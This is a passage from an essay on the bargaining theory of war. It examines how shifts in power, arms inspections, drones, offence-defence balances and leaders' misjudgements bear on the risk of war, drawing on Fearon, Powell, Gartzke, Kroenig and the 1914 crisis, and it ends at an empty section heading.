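The threshold is so low partly because Fearon lets A make all the demands, so A gets all the savings from peace. If B made the offers instead, and war also cost A 2, the safe limit for a single step would rise from 0.356 to about 0.756, and even a sudden jump to 0.7 would not cause a war. Powell points out more generally that a state with more bargaining power gets more of the savings from peace, which helps offset a loss of strength. We can therefore infer little about any real crisis from the exact thresholds, but a sudden rise in strength is still more dangerous than a gradual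 one of the same size.

Krainin (2015) finds that relatively slow shifts in power can cause preventive war if they persist, and that the war may come only after a delay. This result links these models to power transition theory, an older school that attributes major wars to differences in national growth over decades.

### One mechanism behind several kinds of war

Powell argues that first strikes and growing rivals lead to war in the same way. Each state can use force to secure some expected share of the benefits, at the price of destroying part of them. Bargaining breaks down if the amount that one side could secure by force is about to rise by more than peace would save. If the states are very patient and war destroys a fraction d of the benefits, a rise of Δ in one side's chance of winning is enough when

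Δ(1 − d) > d.

With d at 0.2, the chance of winning has to jump by more than 0.25.

A first-strike advantage fits these models because a state that negotiates when it could have attacked gives its rival the chance to strike first. This shifts power to the rival even though neither army has changed. By the same arithmetic, if war destroys 20% of the benefits, at least one state would gain by attacking under any settlement once attacking first raises a state's chance of winning by more than 0.25 compared with being attacked first.

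Land that makes its owner stronger creates the same problem. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Fearon suggests that Finland refused largely because it expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both would have preferred to avoid.

Powell reports that, in Fearon's later work, such concessions don't always lead to war. If each slice of land changes the odds only slightly, the stronger state can take one slice after another without war, each time taking as much as its rival will give up without fighting. War requires a jump in the odds, such as when the loss of a mountain pass exposes the country behind it. Powell adds that the size of jump needed depends on who dictates the terms. If the state gaining the land does, almost any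 jump can be enough, but if the state giving it up does, the odds must shift by at least d/(1 − d), or 0.25 in the example. By the same reasoning, a technology that improves a little each year should be less dangerous than one that is useless until it is finished and then decisive.

A similar problem can arise inside a government. In Powell's model, the faction in power decides whether to go to war and takes most of what the state has. Suppose the state would win with probability 0.6 and war destroys 20%, so war is worth 0.48 to the state as a whole. The ruling faction must give the opposition a tenth of whatever the state holds. It has a 50% chance of staying in office if it settles, but a 90% chance if it fights and wins. The faction will then settle only if the state gets at least about 0.79 of the territory, but the rival state will concede no more than 0.68. The opposition could prevent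 the war by promising to treat the rulers generously after they lose office, if such a promise were credible.

### How such wars end

If a war begins because of a commitment problem, in which promises to keep the peace are not credible, it is hard to see how fighting could end it short of conquest. Leventoğlu and Slantchev count 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, of which 67 ended without total military victory. They argue that a commitment problem that remained when the two sides made peace cannot have caused the war.

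In their model, each side is so eager for peace that it cannot credibly threaten a long war in response to a surprise attack, which makes launching one tempting. The destruction of resources in battle eventually allows a settlement to hold, because it leaves less to win by another attack. By then both sides may have lost more than the prize was worth. Large, rapid shifts of power are necessary but not sufficient for war in this model.

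Fearon (2007), in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, objects that the model makes strong assumptions about how fighting works and can't explain wars in which the two sides seem to have learned something by fighting. Fearon's alternative combines hidden strength with a promise the government can't keep. A government faces rebels who may be weak or strong. If weak rebels accepted a modest offer, they would reveal their weakness, and the government would then cut the offer. So they refuse, and the government can find out how strong they are only by fighting. The longer the rebels survive, the more likely they are to be strong, and eventually the government offers terms that either kind of group would accept. This is a more convincing account of long civil wars than hidden strength alone, because it explains why the sides may go years without a serious offer.

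A limited war can remove a source of growing power without total victory, for example by destroying a weapons factory or capturing a mountain pass. The 67 negotiated endings therefore count against the commitment explanation only where the peace left the original threat in place.

### When deterrence costs more than war

The models so far leave out the cost of armies. Powell includes it and shows that war can occur without any shift in power. Suppose two states together spend 16% of their resources on defence in every period, and a war would destroy 10%. The winner could disband most of its army and keep the savings. If the states are patient enough, at least one of them prefers to fight, even though each could go on deterring the other indefinitely.

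President Eisenhower considered this possibility in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. He wrote to his secretary of state that the United States could deter an attack, but the cost of doing so indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". He concluded that his government might have to consider starting the war at the best moment. The United States did not start one, so the letter shows that a president took the reasoning seriously, but not that the reasoning has ever caused a war.

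Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars*, reach a similar conclusion from a model in which two countries choose how heavily to arm, observe each other's forces, and then decide whether to attack. If war does little enough damage, even evenly matched countries attack to avoid the cost of arming in future. If war is destructive enough, they never attack. Between these extremes, war eventually breaks out, though peace can last a very long time first.

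In Jackson and Morelli's model, war becomes less frequent when additional arms do more to improve the chance of winning. Countries then more often choose forces that offset each other, although they may spend more on them. This result may not be robust, because small changes to such models can reverse their conclusions. For example, an earlier model by Powell, in which states took turns to arm, produced lasting peace. Jackson and Morelli let both sides arm at the same time, which makes lasting peace almost impossible unless war is overwhelmingly costly.

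### Arms programmes that a rival cannot see

In Fearon's model of preventive war, A grows stronger without deciding to, as a country might through economic growth. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large, rapid shifts of power come from military investments, which a government chooses to make. This changes the conclusion, because if B can see a weapons programme and attack before it is finished, A has nothing to gain by starting one, and so there is no programme and no war.

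The danger comes from secret programmes, because A may hope to finish a weapon before B finds out. B knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a secret weapon would win A 0.4 of the territory at B's expense and would cost A 0.2 to build. B can stop any programme by attacking, but B loses 0.1 by doing so, and the attack hurts A equally whether or not A was arming. If B were sure that A was not arming, it would leave A alone, and A would then arm. If B were sure that A was arming, it would attack, and A would do better not to build the weapon. So neither can be predictable. In the stable outcome, A arms a quarter of the time and B attacks half the time, so three-quarters of B's attacks hit a state that is not arming.

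If B's cost of attacking fell to 0.04, A would arm only 10% of the time, but B would still attack half the time, and 90% of its attacks would hit a state with no programme.

Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which investigators found no weapons of mass destruction. They reject the common view that misperception and other irrational behaviour caused the war. They argue that the United States could not rule out a hidden programme, and that no inspector could prove there wasn't one. The absence of weapons can't settle which account is right. Their theory predicts mistaken attacks, but one would also expect a mistaken attack if American officials had talked themselves into believing in the weapons.

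A state cannot dispel suspicion just by saying that its intentions are peaceful. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a commentary on the theory, gives the example of Iran, which insisted that its nuclear programme was peaceful but would have said the same if it had wanted a bomb.

### Inspections that reassure and expose

One objection to Debs and Monteiro's account is that a state that isn't arming can let its rival inspect it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that, with enough access, inspectors could have satisfied the United States that Iraq was not arming, at a small fraction of the cost of a war. On this view, uncertainty alone cannot explain the war, and we also need to explain why states refuse inspections that would keep them safe.

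Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors who can tell whether a state is arming also learn other things, such as where its defences are weak. An agreement therefore has to let inspectors see enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it has learned to attack. For some weapons, no level of access does both, and the inspecting state cannot credibly promise not to exploit what it learns.

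A rival must watch much more closely for weapons that a state can build quickly. Suppose that in any period a secret programme lowers A's payoff by 0.05 and has a 10% chance of success, that success is worth 4 more to A than being caught, and that honouring the agreement is worth 1 more to A than losing it. With δ at 0.9, A will not cheat if B has at least a 27% chance of detecting an unfinished programme in each period. If the chance of success doubles to 20% and nothing else changes, B needs a 68% chance of detecting it.

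By the same logic, a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden bombs would matter less. Weapons that resemble civilian equipment are harder to monitor, so Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to control than cyber weapons of similar importance. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) add in *Dual Use Deception* that nearly all technology has civilian uses, which governments do not want to give up for arms control.

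Coe and Vaynman's most detailed case is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that the programmes were continuing. They relied almost entirely on presumption, because Iraq had hidden so much before that they did not expect to find direct evidence.

Meanwhile, the United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that handled concealment of the programmes also handled his personal security. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind, and in recordings of Saddam's meetings, he and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime.

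This is strong evidence about Saddam's motives. Coe and Vaynman also claim that the war would not have happened without the trade-off, which is harder to accept. By their own account, high-level American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it had weapons to hide, and were largely unaware of how much Saddam feared for his safety. If they had understood his fear, the obstruction would have alarmed them less. Misperception therefore seems to have also helped cause the war.

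The idea explains successful arms agreements as well as failures to agree. Between the world wars the great powers limited large warships without any inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies and newspapers could follow the work. They reached no agreement on armies and air forces, because states could quickly mobilize conscripts and convert civilian aircraft factories to military use. Inspections might have solved this, as they had in Germany after 1918. But Britain refused them, partly because they would have revealed how depleted its stocks of war material were, which would have made France doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

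In the Cold War, satellites let each superpower count the other's missile silos, so the SALT I agreement did not need inspectors. The smaller mobile missiles covered by the later Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty were too easy to hide from satellites. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept such visits itself. Negotiators settled for access to a single production site. A new sensor there could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones, which made the promise not to build banned missiles easier to check and so easier to keep.

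The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Coe and Vaynman take this as a sign that the trade-off explains a substantial part of all failures to control arms. However, they chose the cases to cover varied periods and weapons rather than at random, so the cases show that the trade-off can block an agreement but not how often it does.

### What can make a promise hold

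A rising state has good reason to limit its own power. In the earlier example, if war also costs A 2, a jump in A's chance of winning to 0.7 would provoke B to attack immediately, leaving A with an expected value of 1. If A could permanently limit its chance of winning to 0.35, B would keep the peace and A would get 5. Fearon sees something like this in the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, gives demilitarised zones and abandoned weapons programmes as examples, and asks why rising states do not always bargain away their future strength.

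Part of the answer must be that some kinds of strength are difficult to give away. A state can hand over a province or dismantle a factory, but it can't give up its engineers' knowledge. Iraq lost its weapons programmes after 1991 but kept the people who could rebuild them. Restraint also prevents an attack only if the potential attacker can see it, which raises the problem of inspections again.

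Slowing the change can work too, as the six-step example showed, but A has to go without most of its gains while it waits. A will also be tempted to speed up in secret if it thinks it can reach a safe level of strength before B notices.

The remaining option is outside enforcement. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral monitor could inspect everything and report only whether a state had complied, which in principle would remove the conflict between transparency and security. But both sides would have to trust the monitor, and Iraq's experience with the CIA suggests how easily that trust can fail. A monitor can also only report violations, so someone else has to punish them, and there may be nobody strong enough to punish a great power.

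## The argument that politics decides what technology does

In the models described so far, a new weapon can bring rational states to war only by changing what they know about each other, what promises they can keep or how destructive or expensive fighting would be. Some scholars go further and hold that political aims and rivalries matter more than technology. Either claim could be true without the other, though people often confuse them because both play down the weapon itself. In Fearon's model of preventive war, a weapon that shifts power fast enough can cause a war between two states with no great ambitions, so the technology matters a great deal even though it works through a commitment problem. Someone who thinks wars come from nationalism or revenge, on the other hand, could regard weapons and bargaining as equally secondary.

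### Machines in place of soldiers

In *Blood and robots*, Gartzke (2019) applies bargaining theory to drones and other remotely piloted machines. Gartzke treats security as something armies produce from labour and machinery, much as factories produce goods. Armies have long replaced soldiers with tanks, artillery and aircraft, but they still needed human judgement on the battlefield, so somebody had to be in danger. Remote control lets people exercise that judgement from elsewhere, so a state can kill with little risk to its own people. Gartzke predicts that conflict will become more frequent but less decisive, that rivals will learn less from it about each other's resolve, and that it will tempt both sides to attack civilians.

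When war costs less, states can still reach a deal, but they have more to quarrel about. Suppose A holds 0.52 of a territory and would win a war with probability 0.6. If fighting with soldiers costs A 0.1, war is worth 0.5 to A, and it leaves its neighbour alone. If drones cut the cost to 0.02, war is worth 0.58, and A can credibly demand more. The neighbour may well concede. But A has now raised a dispute it would once have ignored, and every dispute carries some risk of war because each side may misjudge the other's strength or resolve.

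But where one side's machines are obviously superior, the weaker side may give in without a fight. Gartzke accepts this and writes that automation should mainly relocate contests, so that "peace will break out in some places" while states use force over matters they once thought marginal. This doesn't fit well with the prediction of more frequent conflict. American drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen are plausible examples of force in new places, but we can't infer from the argument whether conflict increases overall.

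Gartzke's argument also assumes that machines replace soldiers, but they may kill soldiers without replacing them. Ukraine has relied heavily on drones in its war with Russia, and Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in their *Introduction* to a roundtable in the Texas National Security Review, put the casualties Ukraine has inflicted at over a million. Gartzke's predictions concern a later stage, in which at least one side has almost no soldiers at the front.

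The prediction about resolve follows from the theory of costly signals. Suppose that winning a dispute is worth 0.4 to a determined government and 0.1 to a reluctant one, and that sending troops costs 0.2 while sending drones costs 0.05. Only the determined government would send troops, but either would send drones. A rival can therefore infer that a government is determined if it sends troops, but not if it sends drones. Gartzke adds that drones may even suggest weak resolve, since the state may have fought only because the cost was low.

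Gartzke contrasts this with an episode of *Star Trek* in which two planets fight by computer simulation and send the people counted as casualties to die in disintegration booths. Such a war would show how much each planet was willing to suffer, but not which could defeat the other. A war between robot armies would show whose machines were better but leave each side unsure of the other's resolve. By Fey and Ramsay's reasoning, uncertainty about resolve is less dangerous than uncertainty about strength, so Gartzke's robot wars may be easier to settle than he expects, at least if the more determined side will accept a deal that gives it nothing extra for its resolve.

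Gartzke expects long, indecisive wars because the weaker side will avoid battles it is sure to lose and wait for the stronger side to lose interest. Time then replaces casualties as the measure of resolve. Even when two robot armies fight and one is destroyed, the loser can refuse terms and build more robots. Coalition bombing in 1991 wrecked Saddam Hussein's palaces but did not get him out of Kuwait, which is a good reason to doubt that destroying equipment settles much. The companion claim, that heavy loss of life tends to make wars decisive, is weaker. Iran and Iraq fought for eight years, suffered enormous casualties, and finished roughly where they had started.

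Gartzke's most disturbing prediction is that an enemy with no soldiers to shoot at will turn to terrorism and attacks on cities, because it must find something else that the technological power values. A technological power that has defeated an enemy's robots but not its will to fight faces a similar temptation to attack civilians. Gartzke cites Somalia, where the deaths of 18 Americans persuaded President Clinton to withdraw, and the Allied bombing of cities in the Second World War.

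Neither example quite fits. The Americans who died in Somalia were soldiers. Britain and the United States had hoped that precise bombing would spare them another trench war, and they turned to cities largely because their crews could not hit smaller targets, which modern weapons can do. Gartzke answers that accuracy does not remove the need to hurt an enemy who refuses to give in. That is fair, but the need also existed when battlefields were full of soldiers. Attacks on civilians can also strengthen the resolve they are meant to break, as when the United States sent troops to Afghanistan after the attacks of September 2001. So the temptation to attack civilians seems real, but a weaker side that thinks ahead has some reason to resist it.

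### Whether cheap threats are believable

Zegart (2014) argues in *Deterrence in the Drone Age* that a threat can be more credible when carrying it out requires less blood, treasure and political will. By contrast, the standard example of a costly signal is the American force in Cold War Germany, which was there less to defeat a Soviet invasion than to ensure that American deaths would draw the United States into the war. Drones require little of all three. They put no pilot at risk. A Reaper drone cost about $12 million, a tenth of the price of an F-22 fighter, while keeping one service member in Afghanistan cost about $2.1 million a year. American voters also strongly supported drone strikes on terrorists. In Zegart's view, a government that sends ground troops shows that it is willing to start a fight, but its enemy may expect it to tire, whereas a government that can keep striking at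 no risk has little reason to stop.

Zegart later surveyed 259 foreign military officers studying at American war colleges between 2015 and 2017. According to Stanford FSI's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, the results challenge the belief that costly signals are the most credible. The study concerns states that use advanced drones, then still in development, against opponents that have none. The officers were experienced, but they gave opinions about threats rather than deciding whether to yield to one. Wargames with drones come somewhat closer to such a decision.

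Much of this dispute is about the word "resolve". Zegart uses it to mean the ability to keep fighting, rather than the willingness to accept losses and risk. A state with drones can keep fighting without accepting much of either. In the earlier example, even the reluctant government gains by sending drones, so its rival should believe a threat of more strikes but learns nothing about whether troops would follow. Gartzke and Zegart can both be right about that. Their substantive disagreement is about whether strikes alone hurt the target enough to make it give way, and the bombing of Iraq in 1991 supports Gartzke's view.

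A threat also works only if the target expects the punishment to stop once it complies. In research on counterterrorism that the Atlantic Council summarised in *Grieco in International Politics* (2021), Grieco and Hutto find that drones inflict heavy punishment but make it harder to give clear threats and assurances of restraint. Bargaining theory suggests that the assurances fail because a promise to end strikes is hard to believe when continuing them costs almost nothing, so the target may see no point in giving in.

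Drones lower the domestic political risk of using force. Zegart treats the public support this brings as a source of credibility, while Gartzke sees the same change as letting leaders start or widen a conflict with little debate. If casualties are the main restraint on a leader, drones reduce the leader's losses from war by more than the country's, so the leader, like Powell's ruling faction, may want wars that the country as a whole would not.

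Gartzke extends the argument to occupation. Occupying territory takes so much labour that the burden helped to end European colonialism. Machines that could patrol a conquered city might make conquest worthwhile again, and a government could use the same machines against its own citizens, whose loyalty it would then need less. Gartzke calls part of this highly speculative, and his nearest example is Israel's use of remotely controlled systems to patrol its borders. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) makes a similar forecast of chronic, limited conflict, but for different reasons. It argues that military AI depends on well-developed institutions, and that the liberal order which encourages AI innovation also allows subversion and other conflict short of open war.

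### Who gets the weapon

Kroenig (2021), in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, defends the stronger claim that politics takes precedence over technology. Kroenig objects that analysts ask whether a weapon would tempt a generic nuclear state to strike first, when the answer depends on what the particular state wants. The United States and its allies are broadly satisfied with the international order, so Kroenig expects them to use new weapons to protect it. Russia and China want to revise it, so a military advantage might tempt them to seize territory from a neighbour. The United States might then defend the victim, and the regional war could turn nuclear. On this view, a weapon that cannot threaten anyone's nuclear forces may still raise the risk of nuclear war if it shifts the military balance in eastern Europe or around Taiwan.

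The bargaining model can express this idea. A state is dissatisfied when war is worth more to it than what it already has. Suppose a contented state and an ambitious one each hold 0.55 of what they dispute with a neighbour, and a new weapon would raise either one's chance of winning a war from 0.6 to 0.8. The contented state cares so little about the rest that war costs it 0.5 relative to the prize. The weapon raises the value of war to it from 0.1 to 0.3, still less than the 0.55 it holds, so it has no reason to fight. War costs the ambitious state only 0.1. The weapon raises the value of war to it from 0.5 to 0.7, which is more than it holds, so it starts making demands.

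The ambitious state in this example wanted the territory all along but made no demands until it had the weapon. One scholar could blame the ambition and another the weapon without disagreeing about any fact, so whether politics or technology caused the crisis is largely a question of wording. Kroenig also allows that greater power can produce greater ambition, which makes the two causes even harder to separate.

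Kroenig relies on Fearon's theory but differs from it on who would start a war. He says that new technology can bring war by making the balance of power uncertain or by shifting it rapidly. In Fearon's model, a rapid shift is dangerous because the declining state attacks, and that state may be satisfied with what it has. Kroenig finds it extremely difficult to imagine the United States or its allies using a new advantage to attack Russia or China. But the model implies that Russia or China might attack because it expects America's advantage to grow. Kroenig advises democracies to keep their technological lead and deny new weapons to their rivals. That could deter an attack, but it could also provoke one if the lead were about to widen suddenly.

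As evidence, Kroenig notes that Moscow started 13 of the 17 Cold War crises between the Soviet Union and its nuclear-armed opponents. This supports the idea that dissatisfied states start crises, but it is weak evidence about the effect of technology because it doesn't compare periods when Moscow had gained a new weapon with periods when it had not. American behaviour after the Cold War only partly fits the argument. As Kroenig notes, the United States used its military dominance against terrorists and hostile regional powers but never attacked a nuclear-armed great power. Satisfaction with the international order could explain that restraint, but so could fear of nuclear retaliation. The invasion of Iraq shows that a satisfied power with a large technological lead may still start a war.

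### What armies can do with it

A weapon's effects depend on more than ambition. *Do Emerging Military Technologies Matter for International Politics?* (Horowitz, 2020), a review of research on cyber weapons, drones and AI, reports that scholars disagree about the consequences of these technologies but tend to agree that the consequences depend on whether military organisations can use the technology effectively. In a talk summarised by the research firm NSI (2020), Horowitz added that the main obstacles to adopting an innovation are often organisational rather than financial or technological.

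This gives little support to Kroenig, because an army's competence has nothing to do with whether its government wants more territory. It matters more for bargaining theory, where it has two opposite effects on the risk of war. If armies take years to learn to use a weapon, power shifts gradually, which makes preventive war less likely. But a rival can count drones far more easily than it can judge how well an army will use them, so slow and uneven learning also adds to doubt about who would win, as it did when Russia misjudged Japan's reformed army in 1904.

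Horowitz finds a similar conflict in autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. As Grauer (2020) explains in *Article Review 137*, Horowitz thinks their speed could encourage states to strike first, while doubts about whether their own weapons would work could hold states back. The same doubts make arms control harder, since governments struggle to write limits on a capability they do not yet understand.

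### Rivalry as a cause of new weapons

Politics also affects which weapons exist. Drezner (2019), in *Technological change and international relations*, argues that technology affects world politics and that changes in world politics also affect the pace of technological change. Drezner's main cases are nuclear weapons and the internet, and he argues that a technology's effects depend partly on how far governments drove its development. *Technological Change and the International System* (2021) provides statistical support for the effect of politics on technology. It links faster adoption of technology to periods when power is less concentrated in a few states, and finds that changes in concentration come before changes in adoption.

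If rivalry makes states both arm and fight, new weapons and wars will tend to appear together in the historical record even if the weapons don't make war more likely. Talmadge's Cold War cases raise the same problem for explaining escalation during wars. But a political origin doesn't make a technology harmless. The rivalries of the Second World War produced the atomic bomb, which then changed how much destruction later rivalries could cause. Debs and Monteiro's account of preventive war also begins with a political decision to arm, and that origin doesn't make the resulting weapon less dangerous. Drezner's argument therefore counts against treating technology as a force outside politics, but is compatible with almost everything in bargaining theory.

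### Whether easy attack still matters

Offence-defence theory is a more serious rival to Kroenig's argument than to Fearon's. In Robert Jervis's 1978 version, danger can arise even if no state wants conquest. A state that arms for its own safety makes its neighbours less safe, and they arm in turn. This security dilemma is worst when attack is easy and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If Jervis is right, some technologies could make relations between two contented states dangerous, and knowing the states' aims would not be enough to predict what they do.

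Part of the disagreement between this school and its critics comes from loose definitions. Van Evera includes both military and diplomatic conditions in the offence-defence balance, so anyone who says that politics matters is also saying that the balance matters. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defines the balance more narrowly, as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a defender has spent $10 billion and an attacker would need $15 billion to break through, the balance is 1.5. This definition gives critics a specific number to argue about, though they would still dispute, as Fearon does, whether a lower number by itself makes war more likely.

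It may also be a mistake to label a technology permanently offensive or defensive, because the balance can shift as both sides invest more. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models conflicts with contest success functions, which give an attacker's chance of success for each combination of investments by the two sides. In its simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, growing investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

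A simplified cyberattack shows how this can happen. Suppose a program contains ten flaws, and attacker and defender search for them with equal skill. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker must find one that the defender has missed.

| Chance that each side finds any given flaw | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 9% |
| 50% | about 94% |
| 99% | about 9% |

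When neither side searches much, the attacker usually finds nothing. When both search more, the attacker will almost certainly find something the defender has overlooked. When both search nearly perfectly, the defender overlooks almost nothing. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that this pattern may help explain the effects of AI where it scales up what states can already do.

The pattern has exceptions. Grauer notes that growing investment in precision-guided missiles would probably keep helping attackers, and that states will use several technologies together, with less clear results. Grauer adds that such models omit politics and human error. If leaders believe that attack has the advantage, they may act on that belief long after the advantage has shifted to the defender.

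According to bargaining theory, the middle period would be the dangerous one if the advantage then goes to whoever strikes first. Even an advantage too small to rule out every settlement could be dangerous if a state expected it to pass, because the state would have a reason to use it while it lasted. Offence-defence theorists and bargaining theorists should expect the same thing here, for much the same reason.

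### Leaders who misjudge

Most of these arguments presume rationality, a presumption that the Texas National Security Review's 2026 roundtable challenges. Trinkunas and Lin call it "untenable" and argue that new technology makes matters worse by shortening the time for decisions and flooding leaders with data. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, concentrates on four biases: overconfidence; the planning fallacy, or underestimating how long things will take and what they will cost; the illusion of validity, or trusting a judgement because the story behind it is coherent; and the prominence effect, in which one salient goal displaces the others.

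McDermott explains why new weapons should encourage overconfidence. Weather forecasters are good at predicting rain because they make many forecasts and soon learn which were wrong. Leaders get almost no such practice with nuclear crises or untested weapons. The problem is worst under rulers who hold power personally, because they choose advisers for loyalty and seldom hear that they are mistaken. The problem also occurs outside dictatorships. McDermott's example of misplaced faith in a new machine is the American V-22 Osprey aircraft, whose crashes killed more than sixty people.

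In the bargaining model, the two sides can still find a settlement as long as their estimates of A's chance of winning differ by less than the combined cost of war. If war costs each side 0.1 and B judges correctly, A must overrate its chances by 0.2 to rule out a deal. That threshold falls to 0.04 if drones cut the cost to 0.02 each, and rises to 0.8 if war costs each side 0.4. Overconfidence about winning is therefore most dangerous in the low-cost wars that Gartzke describes.

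The greater worry in the roundtable is nuclear war, where the costs are so high that a leader could make this kind of error and still prefer a settlement. To choose war, the leader would have to misjudge something else, such as whether the enemy could retaliate at all. McDermott gives that example, and also imagines a narcissistic ruler with a terminal illness who no longer cares. Such cases are possible, but their likelihood is hard to estimate from general findings about human judgement. If most people are overconfident most of the time, overconfidence cannot by itself explain why wars begin when they do. McDermott answers that biases, personal rule and fast-changing technology are more dangerous together than separately. That is plausible, though McDermott argues for it mainly by combining separate lines of research.

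Trinkunas and Lin also describe ways technology could improve judgement. Spying on an opponent's networks may reveal its intentions, and AI may help leaders pick out real signals in a crisis. Trinkunas and Lin remain pessimistic about the short to medium term, partly because people tend to swing between distrusting a new system and trusting it too much.

The disagreement with bargaining theory here is substantive, because irrational leaders would bargain differently. Fearon set them aside without denying that they exist. A rational government that meets unexpected resistance in negotiations should lower its estimate of its own strength, but an overconfident one may not. Inspections and costly signals help only if leaders are willing to learn from them. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 could fit either account. Trinkunas and Lin see possible overconfidence in Moscow's apparent expectation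 of a quick victory, but a rational government could also have underestimated Ukraine, whose ability to resist was hard to observe before the war. To decide between them, historians would need to know what Russian officials had learned about Ukraine's strength and whether anyone dared to tell Putin.

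## What historical cases and statistics show

Arguments about new weapons and nuclear war are hard to test because, as the political scientist Talmadge (2023) explains in *Assessing the Role of Emerging Technologies in Wartime Nuclear Escalation Risk*, the weapons do not yet exist and nuclear war almost never happens. Talmadge therefore studies weapons that were new in past conflicts. Political scientists have similarly disputed for decades whether mobilisation plans made Europe's governments "sleepwalk" into the First World War in 1914, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2024) notes.

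### First strikes in July 1914

In a 1984 article, Van Evera argued that European leaders' belief in attacking first, which he called the "cult of the offensive", helped cause World War I. The belief was mistaken. As Sechser, Narang and Talmadge note in *Emerging Technologies and International Stability*, machine guns and barbed wire held back ground offensives and contributed to a bloody stalemate until armies countered them with another new weapon, the tank.

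The 1914 case is still a valid test even though governments were mistaken about the advantage of striking first. Governments act on what they believe, so an imaginary first-strike advantage can rule out a settlement as easily as a real one. If it ruled one out in 1914, some leader should have argued that war was coming however the governments settled their dispute over Serbia. Fearon found no leader who reasoned this way.

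He adds that worries about striking first came quite late. An assassin killed the heir to the Austrian throne on 28 June. By 26 July the German ambassador in London reported that Britain might join France and Russia in a war. Russia ordered general mobilisation only on 30 July, after the governments had spent weeks misleading and misreading each other.

Until the war began, political reasons to wait also competed with the military reasons to attack first. Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor, feared that looking like the aggressor would lose him the support of the Social Democrats at home and turn British opinion further against Germany. In the model, this kind of loss lowers the payoff from war only for the side that attacks first. In the earlier example, A would win with probability 0.7 by attacking and 0.4 if attacked, and no division of the territory could keep the peace. But if the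 loss of support lowers either government's payoff from attacking first by a further 0.06, any division that gives A between 0.54 and 0.56 of the territory will keep the peace.

Fearon thinks the belief in attack was harmful because it left little room for a deal while governments were trying to prove their resolve. In the earlier example with a smaller first-strike advantage (0.6 against 0.45), both sides preferred peace if A's share was between 0.5 and 0.55. If both governments mobilise and make public threats, so that each would lose 0.04 at home by settling, A needs at least 0.54 and B will concede at most 0.51, which leaves no bargaining range. If neither side gained by attacking first and A would win any war with probability 0.55, the same signals would still leave a bargaining range from 0.49 to 0.61.

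Mobilisation was an especially dangerous signal because governments could disagree about what it meant. On 26 July Bethmann Hollweg told his assistant he feared that France and Britain would back Russia without really believing that "for us mobilization means war". He thought they might take it for a bluff and answer with their own.

On preemption, Fearon's reading fits the crisis better than the cult of the offensive does. But preemption is only one of the ten ways Van Evera says easy conquest leads to war. A government that expected attacks to succeed might also have supported Austria more boldly in early July, weeks before anyone worried about losing a race to strike. The fact that those worries came late isn't evidence against this version of the argument.

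Fearon argues that preventive motives matter more than preemptive ones, and cites the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest". That is a sweeping judgement, and even if it is right, it provides little evidence about the effects of technology, because population, industry and alliances changed the balance of power in those decades as well as new weapons.

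### Why three and a half centuries of war settle so little

The record of wars since 1648 provides less evidence than its length suggests about whether war is more likely when attacking is easy, as Van Evera holds, or can be less likely, as Fearon thinks.

To test Van Evera's theory, scholars must first decide which periods favoured the attacker. In 1914, battlefield conditions favoured the defender, but leaders believed the attacker had the advantage. The First World War can therefore count for the theory if a scholar measures beliefs, or against it if they measure weapons. Beliefs are closer to what the theory needs, but scholars may be tempted to infer them from the wars that followed, which would make the test circular.

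Weapons also change for all the great powers at about the same time, so the years within a period are not separate tests. Suppose the centuries since 1648 divide into six periods, three offensive and three defensive. Even if these labels had nothing to do with war, the three offensive periods would be the three most warlike one time in twenty. That is the usual cutoff for statistical significance, so even a perfect pattern would barely meet it. If one defensive period were among the three most warlike, the pattern would be useless as evidence, because a match at least that close would occur by chance half the time.

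Studies of crises can also miss wars that a weapon prevented by keeping a crisis from starting. Suppose a new weapon frightens governments so much that serious crises fall from forty a century to ten, while the share that end in war rises from a quarter to a half. A scholar who studied only crises would conclude that the weapon had doubled the danger, even though the number of wars had fallen from ten to five. Real weapons may well have similarly mixed effects. Sechser and colleagues think nuclear weapons probably kept some conflicts limited and prevented others altogether, while ballistic missiles may have added to the pressure to strike first by shortening the time for decisions.

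Among the causes of war in bargaining theory, private information is the hardest to measure. If an outside scholar could have measured something at the time, a rival government usually could have too, so it wasn't private. Historians can sometimes reconstruct private information from archives, as they have for Japan's estimates of its own army in 1904, but only for a few wars with good records. Statistical studies have to rely on indirect signs of what governments didn't know.

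### Talmadge's Cold War cases

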